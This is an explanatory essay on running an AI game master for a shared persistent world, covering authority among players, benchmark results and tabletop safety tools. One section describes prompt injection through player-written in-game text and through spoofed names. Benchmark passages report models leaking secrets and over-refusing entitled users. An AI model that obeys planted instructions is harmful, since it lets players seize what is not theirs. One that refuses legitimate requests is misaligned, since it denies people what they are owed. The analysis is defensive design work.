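# How an AI game master should run a persistent world shared by many players

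## What an AI game master does in a shared world

A tabletop role-playing game is played through conversation. Each player controls one fictional person, the player's character, and tells the others what that character tries to do. One other participant, the game master, has no player character and instead describes the places, speaks for everyone the characters meet (the non-player characters) and decides whether an attempt succeeds, usually with a rulebook and dice. *Dungeons & Dragons* is the best-known game of this kind. A story can end in an evening or go on for years with the same group.

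An AI game master is a computer system that does this job. In most current designs, a large language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes the descriptions and dialogue, while other programs keep the records and roll the dice.

A persistent world is a game world that continues to exist and change while a player is away. Such worlds developed in online games, where a player can log off in the evening and find by morning that a rival has taken their castle. Starborne, for example, is a strategy game set in space, with matches that last for months and more than 5,000 players on a map, according to PC Gamer's *Massively multiplayer RTS Starborne has entered open beta*. Ordinary program code runs a world like that, so players can do only what the programmers foresaw. A game master can rule on anything a player thinks of, which is the reason to put an AI game master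 in charge of a persistent world. The operator is whoever runs the world and configures the AI, usually a company.

### Narrator, referee and host

*Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (Jørgensen, Tharmabalan et al., 2025) describes the game master of *Dungeons & Dragons* as both storyteller and referee. People who run games for their friends also act as hosts, a job that technical papers tend to leave out. They find out what each player wants from the game, agree with the group on subjects to avoid, and notice when somebody has not spoken for half an hour.

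Much of the hosting happens before play starts. Andrade (2026), in *ChatGPT, LLMs, and Automating the Fun Out of Roleplaying*, describes a campaign in which several nations compete for a vast pit full of relics. Andrade, the game master, invented one nation, a military dictatorship, and asked each player to invent another as their character's homeland, with a reason the character could not return. Later, the dictatorship's soldiers found the party resting. They recognised one character as a noble by the arms on her shield and let slip that they had met another member of her family. She could not go home because her family's heir was missing, so the fight that followed was about getting answers as well as staying alive.

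Andrade thinks that a group loses this when it lets a chatbot do the inventing. One happy campaign isn't enough to show that, and an AI game master could ask its players the same questions. But someone has to ask them. The narrator had a plot to tell in that scene because the host had asked those questions weeks earlier.

The roles can also conflict. When a shy player's first bold plan depends on a die roll and the roll is bad, the game master as referee has to let the plan fail, even though as host it would much rather let the plan succeed.

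### One turn

Software breaks the game master's work into turns. A player types an action, and the system makes a ruling on whether the action is possible and what follows from it. The system then updates the world state (the stored record of places, possessions, events and relationships) and narrates the result.

Huang, Li and Fang (2026) trace one such turn through their own system in *Orchestrated Reality*. The system keeps the world state as a set of files, such as one for a town, one for a non-player character and one for the player. The player's character stands in a town square and wants to go into the tavern. A program first looks up where the character is and who is near enough to notice, here a barkeep and a guard. It passes this information to a language model along with the player's words. The model returns two things together. The first is a short passage of prose, in which a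 heavy oak door opens on a smell of ale and woodsmoke and the barkeep looks up from wiping a glass. The second is a single line that proposes changing the character's recorded position to the tavern.

Ordinary code then checks the proposed line, and only a line that passes enters the world state. Walking into a public tavern requires no dice roll, so the ruling is yes. The system saves the new position and adds an entry to a log of all events, and the player reads about the ale.

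Early systems lacked this separate record. AI Dungeon, which Latitude introduced in 2019, began as a language model that continued the player's text, and Jørgensen and colleagues point out that it did not track the world at all. A character held a sword only as long as the model kept writing it into the story. Their system, ChatRPG, has one AI agent that narrates and another that acts as archivist. Twelve people compared it with a simpler version and preferred it.

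ChatRPG and the system of Huang and colleagues each serve a single human player. About five people have tried the Huang system informally over three months, and its planned player study has not yet taken place, so the tavern example is evidence only of how a turn can work.

*CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) is a better-tested case, though still a small one. It describes an automated game master for short adventures of three rooms each, which nine experienced players tried. Six of them felt that their choices had little or no impact on the game. The researchers attributed this to a conflict between two of their aims, keeping the plot coherent and letting players change it. They used models such as GPT-4o-mini, which are far behind those of late 2026, so this result is a poor guide to how a current system would score. A stronger model would still face the conflict,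 which gets harder to manage when players want to change the plot in different directions.

### When one player becomes two hundred

A persistent world might have 200 players, five of whom have formed a party, a group whose characters travel together. Three of them, Ana, Ben and Chen, like battle, while the other two, Dara and Eli, like court intrigue, such as bribery and stealing letters.

The party reaches a toll bridge held by a baron's soldiers. Ana types that her character charges the gate, and at almost the same moment Dara types an offer of gold to the captain. A game master with one player could rule on either action in seconds, but these two conflict. The captain won't take a bribe while under attack, and if he takes the gold first, Ana has nobody to fight. If the software handles messages in the order they arrive, the fastest typist decides for all five players whether the party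 fights or pays to cross.

This already happens on a small scale. In a help page dated 2023, the makers of AI Dungeon set no limit on how many people can join a multiplayer game, but they suggest four and warn that adventures "can get a little crazy with overlapping actions". Tabletop games avoid this in battle by having players take turns, in an order partly decided by dice, and Berlaimont and colleagues do the same. Taking turns works well for a party of five, but in a world of 200 players, nobody will wait for 199 others to act.

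Suppose Ana gets her way and the party burns the bridge. The other 195 players lose it too, and some of them may have been running caravans across it. Even a unanimous vote of the party would have left them out. Five players make ten pairs who could get in each other's way, and 200 players make 19,900. Most of those pairs will never meet, but the players in any pair can still affect each other through something they share, such as a bridge.

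If a bad ruling destroys a bridge in a shared world, the bridge is still down next week for everyone. In a solo game, a bad ruling spoils only one story, and the log that Huang and colleagues keep lets the player return to any earlier state and branch off from there. Two hundred people cannot each branch off and still share a world. If the operator restores the bridge by rolling the world back three days, all the players lose what they did in those days, including those who had done well.

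Each square of the map in *CriticaLLM* can hold notes on what has happened there, and the program gives those notes to the language model whenever a character comes near. Berlaimont and colleagues wanted to keep prompts short within a single adventure, but in a persistent world the notes would also preserve lasting changes of this sort, so a stranger who rode up to the river a month later would find charred timbers. The program's rule for deciding who shares a scene would be less suitable. It groups characters who are within three squares of each other, and the links form a chain, so if A is near B and B is near C, all three share a scene even when A and C are far apart. This works for four adventurers in a corridor, but it could put an entire market crowd into one scene.

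Players also keep secrets from each other. Suppose Eli has been writing to the baron for weeks without telling the rest of the party. The game master has to remember the letters, or the baron's captain will greet Eli as a stranger. It also has to hide them from Ana, who could guess the secret if the captain is slightly too friendly. At a table, the game master can pass Eli a note. The system of Huang and colleagues shows the player only the narration and never the record behind it, which is part of what secrecy requires, but with one player it has only one view to write. With 200 players, the game master has to write 200 different accounts from the same facts, and the accounts have to agree wherever two players saw the same thing.

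### What exists in late 2026

The product closest to this in ambition is Voyage, which Latitude launched in April 2026. It is a text-based platform on which users design worlds, and Outlook Respawn's *Design Your Own World* (2026) lists persistence among its features. The fullest account of how it works is Latitude's press release, *Voyage Launches the First AI-Native RPG Platform, Signaling the Future of Gaming*, so the details that follow are company claims. A program called World Engine runs on top of the language model. Latitude describes it as deterministic, which ordinarily means that the same input always gives the same result. It tracks health, belongings, money, geography and relationships across thousands of turns, so that the model cannot override them by improvising. Non-player characters remember past meetings and hold grudges, and the game keeps developing after a player logs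 off. Latitude adds that nearly 60% of early users call Voyage revolutionary, but gives neither their number nor the question they answered. GamesBeat's *Latitude launches AI adventure Voyage to kill the scripted RPG* follows the release closely and contains no independent test.

Latitude calls the engine an "impartial Game Master", meaning that it doesn't give in to players, unlike AI that goes along with whatever they want. Latitude doesn't say whether the engine is fair between Ana and Dara.

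Voyage has multiplayer. According to Latitude's 2026 help page *How do I get Voyage Access?*, players needed an invitation code to join the beta, or test version, but anyone could join a multiplayer game as a guest and look for open games on the company's Discord server. This sounds more like small groups meeting for a session than one population sharing a world, though the launch release gives no figure for how many people can play together. The older AI Dungeon is more explicit about who is in charge of a group. Whoever starts a multiplayer game is its host. The AI narrates, but the host chooses the AI model for everyone, and only the host can remove or block another player.

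The Japanese company SpiralAI has publicly described the job in more detail, though it too is describing its own product. Its founder, the physicist Yuichi Sasaki, gave the description in a talk in Tokyo on 10 November 2026, which 各務 (2026) covered for the trade site GameBusiness.jp in *SpiralAI・佐々木雄一氏が語る「AIゲームマスター」の設計思想*. In SpiralAI's AI Story Chat, a player exchanges text messages with AI characters while a narrator sets the scene and other characters join in. Sasaki would like a single line from the player to set off about two pages' worth of a novel. He said an AI game master needs four functions to do this: memory, consistency of character, rulings and consistency of the world.

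An AI game master needs to remember past conversations to respond when a player suggests going to the cave "as we promised yesterday". SpiralAI uses a specialist agent to pick out the memories relevant to the moment, because rereading every past conversation gets expensive and does not reliably improve the answer, and summaries drop small promises. In a shared world, the system would also need to track which player each memory belongs to, because Dara should not hear about a promise the barkeep made to Ana in private.

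To keep a character consistent, the company writes new instructions for each scene, reasoning that a fixed personality description stops fitting once the character's relationship with the player has changed. A second player complicates this too, because the barkeep may by now adore Ana and distrust Ben while both are standing at the bar.

To illustrate a ruling, Sasaki describes a player who announces that the enemy dragon has suddenly exploded. An ordinary chatbot may well accept this. In SpiralAI's design, a dedicated AI judges the claim and may allow it if it is persuasive enough, depending on how strict the game's designers want to be. The system can also adjust the difficulty when a player seems about to stop having fun. This works well for a single player, but on a shared battlefield, making the dragon easier for Ana also makes it easier for Ben, who may have wanted a hard fight.

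Keeping the world consistent means, among other things, that nobody crosses a country in a few minutes or enters a place the game has not yet opened, and that a building in ruins on Monday is not whole again on Tuesday. Of the four functions, this one changes least in kind when more players join, because a ruined building is ruined for all of them. However, the game master has more to keep track of.

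SpiralAI began offering the underlying technology, SpiralLLM, in October 2026. It divides the work among several specialist AIs, according to GameBusiness.jp's *SpiralAI、「AIライザ」開発から生まれた「SpiralLLM」提供開始* (2026). Sasaki compared this to Claude Code, in which several AI agents cooperate on programming, but said speed was a major difficulty. As 各務 reports, a game would not work if each reply took five minutes.

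*Fortnite Will Give Kids What They've Always Wanted* (MacLeod, 2026) reports that Whenere, the novelist Neal Stephenson's company, is bringing an AI-driven storytelling platform to the online game Fortnite. AI-driven stories may therefore reach a much larger audience, but that doesn't guarantee a shared world, since each player can have a private story.

None of these systems uses one AI to run a world shared by thousands of people. AI Story Chat and most of the research prototypes handle one player at a time, and Latitude has published no results for large groups. Starborne put thousands of people on one map, but without an AI game master. Huang and colleagues leave even several AI characters thinking and acting at the same time to future work, and they warn that a separate model for each would multiply the cost. The imagined world has 200 people, compared with 5,000 on Starborne's map,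 but it is still larger than any group for which these developers have published results.

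## Deciding whose instructions count

Before anybody plays, the operator of a shared world has to decide whose instructions the AI game master will follow, and on which matters. In a solo game, it follows the player's instructions, within the rules. A world of 200 players also has a founder (the player who invented the world and opened it to others), parties that act together, and players who are offline when something happens to their property. The table proposes one possible order of authority, which has not been tested with players. "Developer" means the company that trained the AI model.

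| Who | Controls | Does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Hard safety rules | The story |
| Operator | The rules of play, who may join, what staff may read | The developer's safety rules |
| World founder | Premise and tone, such as how magic works | Other players' characters and private messages |
| Party | Joint decisions, such as the route or the shared purse | A member's own character, or anyone outside the party |
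| Single player | What their character attempts, their own secrets and content limits | Whether the attempt succeeds |
| Absent player | Standing orders for their character and belongings | What others do elsewhere in the meantime |

Whose instructions should prevail depends on what is being decided, so a single ranking of players would fail. The founder outranks a newcomer on how magic works but shouldn't decide that the newcomer's character falls in love. The party can vote four to one to go to the toll bridge, but it can't vote to make Eli's character draw a sword. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, recommend that real systems derive authority from ownership, delegation and consent. In a game, Ana owns her character, the party can delegate the talking to Dara, and everyone who joins consents to the founder's premise.

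Most founders also play, so their use of power needs watching. AI Dungeon lets only the host remove a player, which is fine among four friends. In a world that lasts for years, the founder's character will make enemies, and the founder could use such powers against them. Founders should therefore only be able to set rules that apply to everyone, including themselves.

Absent players are the easiest to treat unfairly. Suppose Chen goes away for two weeks and the party votes to pay a bribe with Chen's gold. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, contains a rule for AI agents working on their own that would suit this case. The agent and the user agree beforehand on what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must stop and ask, and the agreement expires at a set time. Chen could leave orders for the character to guard the camp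 and lend nobody more than ten coins. After a month the orders would lapse, and the character would move to the safety of an inn. OpenAI also wants its models to prefer reversible actions. By that standard, the party could borrow Chen's horse but not sell it.

An order of authority settles conflicts between levels but not between equals. At the toll bridge, Ana wants to charge the bridge and Dara wants to offer gold, and both have every right to do so. The game master still needs a way to combine their preferences, or at least to decide who goes first.

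### One slot for all the players

Chat models are poorly prepared for this. They learn from conversations with three fixed slots, for the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the model's replies. When several people share a chat, the software typically puts all their messages in the user slot, with a name in front of each. Yang and colleagues had to do this in their experiments because the interfaces they used had no separate slots for different users.

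Training reinforces this, because a model first learns to give one good reply to all the text it is given. Later, people compare pairs of replies, and the developer turns their choices into a single score for the model to maximise. If Ana would rate a scene nine out of ten and Dara would rate it two, the score doesn't record the difference. Yang and colleagues argue that this training gives a model no rule for handling conflicts between users, so it may side with whoever writes most assertively or most often.

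The October 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI's written rules, had the same gap. It ranked OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the "developer" (OpenAI's word for the customer who builds an application, here the operator), then those of the user. When two instructions at the same level conflicted, the later one replaced the earlier. That makes sense when one person changes their mind. Applied literally to a party, it would arbitrarily favor whoever typed last, so Dara could overrule Ana by waiting for her to type first.

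OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company wants its models to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Ana and Dara are both users, so this division doesn't rank one above the other. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new text similar to the old in philosophy and in practice.

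The new version does add material that a game master could use: an updated chain of command, a subsection on reading people's intentions from context, and five values, one of which, care, includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. If the party spends Chen's gold while Chen is on holiday, Chen is surely affected. But a rule about the gold would protect Chen better than concern for Chen would, and the operator is the one who can write that rule.

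OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which they can. A game operator could likewise fix a few hard rules for every world and let founders change the rest. Under the 2025 Spec, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts a default against swearing without having to mention swearing. But in a shared scene, one player's request would expose the others to swearing too. Groups should therefore be stricter than OpenAI and change a default that affects the whole party only when the party explicitly agrees.

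The names in front of the messages are also a weak point, because they are ordinary text. Ana could type a line that begins with Dara's name and agrees to lend Ana 100 gold pieces. In OpenAI's message format, the application, never the model, sets the slot a message belongs to. The operator's software should likewise attach each player's name based on the account that sent the message, and treat any name inside the message as part of what that player typed.

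### The problem as a formula

Yang and colleagues state the whole problem as one formula. Written out player by player, the task is to find the action $a$ in $\mathcal{A}$ that makes the following sum as large as possible, while $a$ stays inside the permitted set $\mathcal{F}$:

$$w_1 U_1(a; C_1, p_1) + w_2 U_2(a; C_2, p_2) + \dots + w_N U_N(a; C_N, p_N), \qquad a \in \mathcal{F}(C^{\text{share}}, \Pi)$$

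Under this formula, the game master chooses the rule-permitted action with the highest weighted total of benefit to the users. The symbols mean the following for the party at the toll bridge.

- $a$ is one thing the game master could do next, such as having the captain accept Dara's gold. $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all such things.
- $N$ is the number of players, here five, and $i$ stands for any one of them.
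- $U_i$ is player $i$'s utility, a number for how well the action serves that player, privacy included.
- $C_i$ is what player $i$ has told the game master in private. Eli's letters to the baron belong here.
- $p_i$ is player $i$'s authority, for example Dara's if the party has made her its negotiator.
- $w_i$ is the weight that player $i$'s utility receives. It is zero or more, and somebody has to choose it, because the formula doesn't supply it.
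- $C^{\text{share}}$ is what the players share, such as the sight of the bridge and the soldiers.
- $\Pi$ is the written policy, including the order of authority, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of actions that the policy permits.

The policy sets two hard limits. Under precedence, when two people's requests conflict, the game master may not favour the person with less authority. Under access control, it may reveal private information only to people the policy authorises.

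Some invented scores out of ten show how the parts work together.

| Action | Ana | Ben | Chen | Dara | Eli | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight the soldiers | 9 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 25 |
| Bribe the captain | 4 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 28 |
| Show everyone Eli's letters | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 36 |

Revealing the letters has the highest total by far, but the game master can't do it because the letters are Eli's and $\mathcal{F}$ excludes the action before anyone adds up the scores. Of the other two actions, the bribe beats the fight by 28 to 25. If Ana had founded the world and the operator doubled her weight for it, the fight would win by 34 to 32. This is a good reason to give founders control over particular matters rather than extra weight, which would favour Ana slightly in every scene.

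### What Muses-Bench measured

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, Muses-Bench, to measure how well models obey this kind of policy, and tested 26 models on three office tasks. The newest models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which came to ChatGPT in July 2026.

The first task gives the assistant conflicting orders. A chief executive might tell it to halt work on a new model and draft an announcement, while an engineer tells it to continue and post updates to a personal blog. The assistant has to list the requests it accepts and then carry them out. Gemini 3 Pro was best at choosing, scoring 97.3 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both accepting a bad request and rejecting a good one. Nearly every model carried out requests less accurately when the requests conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% accuracy to 62%. Stronger models fell less, with GPT-5.6 Sol going from 94.2% to 86.8% and GLM-5.3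 from 94.2% to 91.2%.

In the second task, the assistant guards confidential information such as a salary database. Some users may see it. Others may not, and try to get it with false credentials, pressure or role-play. The third task is to find a meeting time for people who don't all volunteer their availability. Scores for four of the stronger models show how differently they fail:

| Model | Kept secrets | Served authorised users | Arranged meetings |
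|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever leaked private information, but partly because it also refused people who were entitled to an answer. A game master with this fault would refuse to read Eli's own letters back to Eli. GLM-5.3 did well on both counts, so a model can protect private information and still share it with the people entitled to it.

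Privacy scores also fell as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 in the first round and 91.1 in the tenth. Most of the decline came in the first six rounds and scores then levelled off, so it would be wrong to extrapolate the decline to the thousandth turn. But ten rounds is perhaps half an hour of play, and Eli's secret has to last for weeks. A game master that keeps a secret in a short test may still reveal it later the same evening.

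Much of the difficulty came from having several people in the conversation. Yang and colleagues reran the meeting task with four models, keeping the same constraints on the meeting but letting one organiser answer from everybody's calendars. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. A party could get some of this benefit by naming a spokesperson for joint decisions, though its quieter members would have less say.

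The presence of authorised users affected how well models kept a secret from an attacker, but the effect differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell by 20.2 points over the conversation when authorised and unauthorised users were both present, but by only 6.6 when it faced the attacker alone. GPT-5.2 leaked in 32% of conversations when it was alone with an attacker and in none when authorised users were also present. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that keeps secrets in private chats will also keep them in a group, or the reverse.

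Writing down an order of authority helped only some models. The researchers gave four of them a register of who everyone was, with a procedure for resolving conflicts. Qwen3-30B improved by 7.3 points at carrying out conflicting instructions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 5.8 points worse. In a different trial, the researchers removed all the lower-ranking requests before the input reached two of the models. GPT-4o-mini gained 15.3 points, and Qwen3-30B did slightly worse, by a margin small enough to be chance. All four are older models. Newer ones may make better use of a written policy, but an operator would have to test that on the model it uses.

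Job titles also caused trouble. In one variant, Yang and colleagues usually gave the highest authority to an intern or junior employee and explained that authority followed ownership of the task. Three of the four models handled this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points, apparently because it still gave some weight to seniority. Characters in role-playing games often have grand titles. A player whose character is High Queen can command the palace guard, but has no more say over how the game master runs the world than a player whose character is a stable boy.

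Muses-Bench is a limited guide to games. Its users are simulated office workers, and its policies and weights are fixed in advance, so it measures how well a model follows given rules. Yang and colleagues leave how to weigh people's preferences to future work. A model could score 100 on every task and still be unable to judge whether the fight or the bribe is fairer to the party.

### Players who misreport what they want

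Even with perfect obedience and agreed weights, the game master has to find out the players' utilities, and players can lie about them. In the invented scores, Ana gives the fight nine and the bribe four. If she claims ten and zero instead, the totals become 26 for the fight and 24 for the bribe, so the fight wins. Dara can respond by claiming ten for the bribe and zero for the fight, which puts the bribe ahead again by 26 to 24. Soon all five players are reporting only tens and zeros, and the game master can't tell how much any of them minds either outcome.

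Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study this problem in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a machine acts for a person and must learn what the person wants from what the person does. In the multi-principal version, the machine acts for several people with different wishes. Fickinger and colleagues point out that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply here too. With three or more possible outcomes, any rule that always gives a definite answer and doesn't just obey one person will sometimes let somebody gain by misreporting what they want. A majority vote between two options avoids this, since Ana can do no better than vote for the fight. But players in an open world seldom face just two options, and a majority vote ignores how strongly people feel.

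They then look at a case in which people have to give something up to lie. People first choose among several options for themselves and live with what they get, while the machine watches. The machine then chooses for everyone and tries to maximise the total benefit. Anyone who wants to mislead the machine has to pick options they like less during the first stage, which makes lying less tempting. If Dara wants to convince the game master that she hates all combat, she has to walk out of every tavern brawl, including the ones she would have enjoyed.

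This theory is about idealised players, but it suggests that a game master should give more weight to what players do over many sessions than to what they say when a decision is due. It also suggests a weakness in a persistent world, where a player could pretend for a week and benefit for a year. The game master would have to keep revising its picture of each player to make such pretence less worthwhile.

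### A planned betrayal

Suppose Eli's letters were part of a plan to open the party's castle to the baron's soldiers on Friday. The world's rules allow betrayal, and all the players knew that when they joined. Ana, who suspects something, asks the game master whether any of her companions is working for the baron.

Eli has authority over the letters. Ana can't demand them, the party can't vote to see them, and the founder gets no special access. The operator's staff may read them if somebody files a complaint. So far the case resembles the salary database, but events in a game can change who is entitled to know. If Ana's character searches Eli's saddlebags and the game master rules in her favor, she finds a letter and may show it to the others, because she earned the secret within the story.

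False identities also need different treatment. An office assistant can treat anyone who poses as someone else as an attacker. In a game, Ana's character can legitimately dress up as the baron's courier to fool the captain. The captain can believe the disguise while the game master still treats Ana as Ana. But if Ana falsely claims in a message to work for the operator, that is an attack, just as it would be in an office.

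Outright disclosure is only one of the ways to give Eli away. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, study AI agents that act for one person while talking to somebody whose interests may conflict, as when an agent sells a car and the buyer wants to know the seller's lowest price. Their benchmark, PrincipalBench, distinguishes several failures, and most of them have a close equivalent in the game:

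- The agent reveals the fact. The game master tells Ana about the letters.
- It gives the fact away by its manner. The captain nods to Eli a little too warmly.
- It puts the fact into a document. Ana asks for a summary of last week's events, and the letters are in it.
- It refuses its own side. Eli asks to reread the letters and the game master declines.

Of 13 models, nine failed in no more than about 20% of cases. Three failed in more than half, almost always by refusing legitimate requests. The difference depended more on the individual release than on the company, with Qwen3-32B in the better group and Qwen3.5-27B in the worse one. Li and Shi tried special instructions and extra training, but each either reduced leaks and increased refusals or did the reverse. They think this trade-off is built into the problem. GLM-5.3 did well on both counts in Muses-Bench, which is some reason to doubt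 that, though the tasks differ. PrincipalBench is also morally simpler than the castle case, because the car buyer is an outsider, whereas the game master serves Ana as much as Eli.

So the game master shouldn't lie to Ana, and it shouldn't help Eli more than the rules allow. It can answer her question by saying that it never discusses other characters' private affairs, then asking what her character would like to do about her suspicion. It has to give that answer every time, even when nobody is plotting anything, because refusing only when there is a secret would reveal that there is one.

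Software can handle much of this. Yang and colleagues recommend authorisation checks outside the model, because instructions alone didn't prevent leaks. For the castle, the operator could use two model calls. The first receives the letters and determines what the captain visibly does, such as waving the party through without a search. The second writes Ana's account from that visible action and what her character already knows. It can't leak the letters because it never receives them. Ana should still be able to wonder why there was no search, since any alert person at the bridge would notice that.

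### Text that players leave in the world

Players also write things that the game master will read later, such as signs, diaries and names for ships. Ben might carve a message into a milestone saying that the game master must give 50 gold pieces to anyone called Ben who touches the stone. In a system with place notes like those of Berlaimont and colleagues, the model would receive his words a month later along with the description of the road.

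This is the game version of prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that an AI will read. The 2025 *Model Spec* gives the example of a user who pastes in an article on productivity whose postscript contains an instruction to search the user's email for a sensitive number and send it to a stranger. OpenAI wants the assistant to not follow the instruction and to ask the user about it. Quoted text and the output of other programs generally carry no authority unless somebody with authority has granted it. By that rule, the game master should treat Ben's carving as a fact about the milestone, which the next traveller can read, and should not transfer any gold because of it.

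The rule has an exception. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI clarified in October 2025 that a model may sometimes treat a program's output as having implied authority, if that fits what the user wants and has no unintended side effects. A game master relies on something like this all the time, because the world state is a program's output. When the record shows that the bridge has burned down, the game master has to accept it. The record therefore needs to show who wrote each entry, because a line that the game's own code saved after a ruling can bind the game master, but a line that Ben typed can't, even if it is stored in the same file.

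Some player-written text has power within the story. If the townspeople elect Dara's character mayor and she posts a decree against carrying swords in the market, the guards should enforce it because the world state lists her as mayor. A forged copy of the decree would fool them only if the game master ruled that it did. Similarly, a magic scroll opens a locked door because the game's code recorded that property when the scroll was created. A player who writes "this opens all doors" on a blank sheet doesn't give it that power. Players will also try to talk the game master into such things directly, which is a problem for its rulings.

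## Setting content limits for a mixed group

Suppose Ben and Dara are exploring together when Ben opens a cellar door and the game master describes giant spiders behind it. Ben is delighted, but Dara has a phobia and would rather quit than read about spiders. Under the order of authority above, each player controls their own content limits, but a limit that protects Dara can spoil the scene for Ben because they share it. Tabletop groups have worked on this problem for more than 20 years, and an AI game master can copy most of their methods. However, their basic rule, that the most sensitive player decides, fails in a world of 200 players.

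### How tabletop groups do it

Many groups hold a meeting called session zero before the first adventure to agree on what kind of game they want. In *D&D and You*, an interview study of young adult players, a player named Nick says his game master asks what makes people uncomfortable and tells them which difficult themes are coming.

Groups often sort these subjects into lines and veils. A line is a subject that never appears in play, and a veil covers something that may happen but nobody describes. White (2020), in *The Discourse of Player Safety in the Forge Diaspora, 2003-2013*, traces both terms to the game designer Ron Edwards, who introduced them in 2003. If a group draws a line at torture, no character tortures anyone. If it draws a veil, the baron's captain may confess under torture, but the story jumps from the closing cell door to the confession. For groups that get along, Edwards's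 rule was that "the most sensitive person draws the line."

Nobody can list every problem in advance, so John Stavropoulos, who organised games for strangers at conventions, created the X-Card. In *Safety Tools for Simulations and Role-Playing Games*, he has the game master put a card marked with an X on the table and ask whether everyone agrees to use it. Any player can then tap the card without giving a reason, and the group edits out what just happened. If it isn't clear what to remove, somebody calls a break and asks the player privately.

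Stavropoulos has seen people use the card hundreds of times. One player, who was trying to quit smoking, used it when a character lit up. Another use came after somebody introduced funny elves into a realistic horror game. In the most serious example, a player began to react to a past trauma while Stavropoulos was acting out turbulence on a plane, and the group had to stop playing altogether.

The card also takes a decision away from the game master. Stavropoulos told White that without it, the game master decided how seriously to take concerns that players raised and sometimes ignored them. An AI game master could ignore players' concerns too. The operator should therefore build the card as a button that triggers ordinary code, so that players don't have to persuade a language model.

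Beau Jágr Sheldon's toolbox gives players finer control. Sheldon (2013), in *Script Change*, asks the group to start by choosing a film rating, which can differ by subject, so that a group might allow swearing at an R rating but keep intimacy at G. The players then list what they want to see, what they would rather not have described and what they want to avoid entirely. Nobody writes names next to the items. During play, anyone can call for one of three main tools:

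- Rewind takes the group back to an earlier point, and the scene goes differently.
- Fast-Forward skips the description, but the event still happened.
- Pause stops play until the person who called it is ready, or the group agrees to go on.

In a text chat, players type <<, >> or II, which suits software well. Groups can also agree to use Rewind on a bad die roll, but the player must then do something reasonably different. Otherwise Ana could keep attacking the same guard until she rolled a hit.

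### Evidence and objections

Most new tabletop rulebooks mention some way of signalling discomfort, according to Rascal's *The X-Card was created because Dave didn’t like the vibe*. There is much less evidence that these tools work. In *D&D and You*, three players described session zero, and players whose groups had set boundaries badly said this had left them in an uncomfortable position. Lasley and Ruiz Ezquerro's *Guiding the Game*, a survey of 415 *Dungeons & Dragons* players, found that good facilitation by the game master was associated with clarity, support and group cohesion. This is a reason to take the host's job seriously, but the survey's scales didn't cover safety tools, and neither study compares groups that use them with groups that don't.

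Experienced users mostly report good results, but people who had a bad time may have left before anyone asked them. Bowman and Hugaas raise this problem of survivor bias in *Philosophies of Psychological Safety in Analog Role-playing Game Discourses*, their review of 105 texts. An operator could detect these departures more easily than a convention organiser, because it can check its logs to see who pressed the button and who stopped playing soon afterwards.

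Rare use is also hard to interpret, since an unused button could mean either that nobody needed it or that nobody dared to press it. In the forum thread *Have You Used The X Card Or Seen It Used In Person?*, one contributor says that an organised-play group hardly ever used the card, and asks whether it justifies the printing and explaining. That concern matters less in software, where a button is easy to provide.

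Some players think the tools make games timid. White cites a 2010 forum post arguing that people don't know their lines until somebody crosses them, so a discussion beforehand rules out whole areas that would have been fine. That is a fair criticism of long lists, but it also supports the X-Card, which a player needs only when something goes wrong. Other critics say adults should just talk to each other. White observes that most of them have a stable group of friends in mind, while Stavropoulos was thinking of strangers at conventions. Players in a persistent world are also mostly strangers to each other.

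The game designer Vincent Baker worried in 2013 that the card might subtly provoke people and make a game less safe. Stavropoulos agrees that players can go further because they know others can stop them, but says this is rare. Baker later told White he had completely changed his mind, because tools that players carry from game to game provide safety that a game's own rules can't.

An objection from another designer, Meguey Baker, is harder to answer. Editing out an event without discussion reminds her of families that hide abuse by acting as though nothing happened. She prefers Script Change, and Stavropoulos now tells game masters to ask whether players would like a different tool. An AI game master should offer several tools. After an edit, it should let the player talk about what happened, with a human if possible.

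Bowman and Hugaas note that high-status players may find safety tools easier to use than newcomers do. An AI game master has an advantage here because a player can signal to it without anyone else noticing. *Skill Check* (Góngora et al., 2023) recommends that AI game masters have adjustable boundaries and give players a silent way to show discomfort, but it does not test either. A tutorial could have every new player use this signal once, much as Stavropoulos usually uses the X-Card on himself early in a game to show that it is no big deal.

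### Limits that players can't remove

Players' lines add to the limits set by the law, the AI's developer and the operator. A scene is allowed only if it stays within all of these limits.

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec has a level of rules, just below its hard rules, that only OpenAI can set and that may vary with the user's age. This is awkward when all the players' messages share one user slot. If one of the five players is 15, the operator has to keep the whole scene suitable for a 15-year-old or have the model write to each player separately.

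The operator then rates the world's content. Sheldon's idea of rating each subject separately works better than a single letter rating, since a world about war might allow realistic battles but no sexual content.

### Rules on minors

Several American states now regulate how chatbots treat children. They wrote these laws mainly with AI companions in mind, but an AI game master could fall under them.

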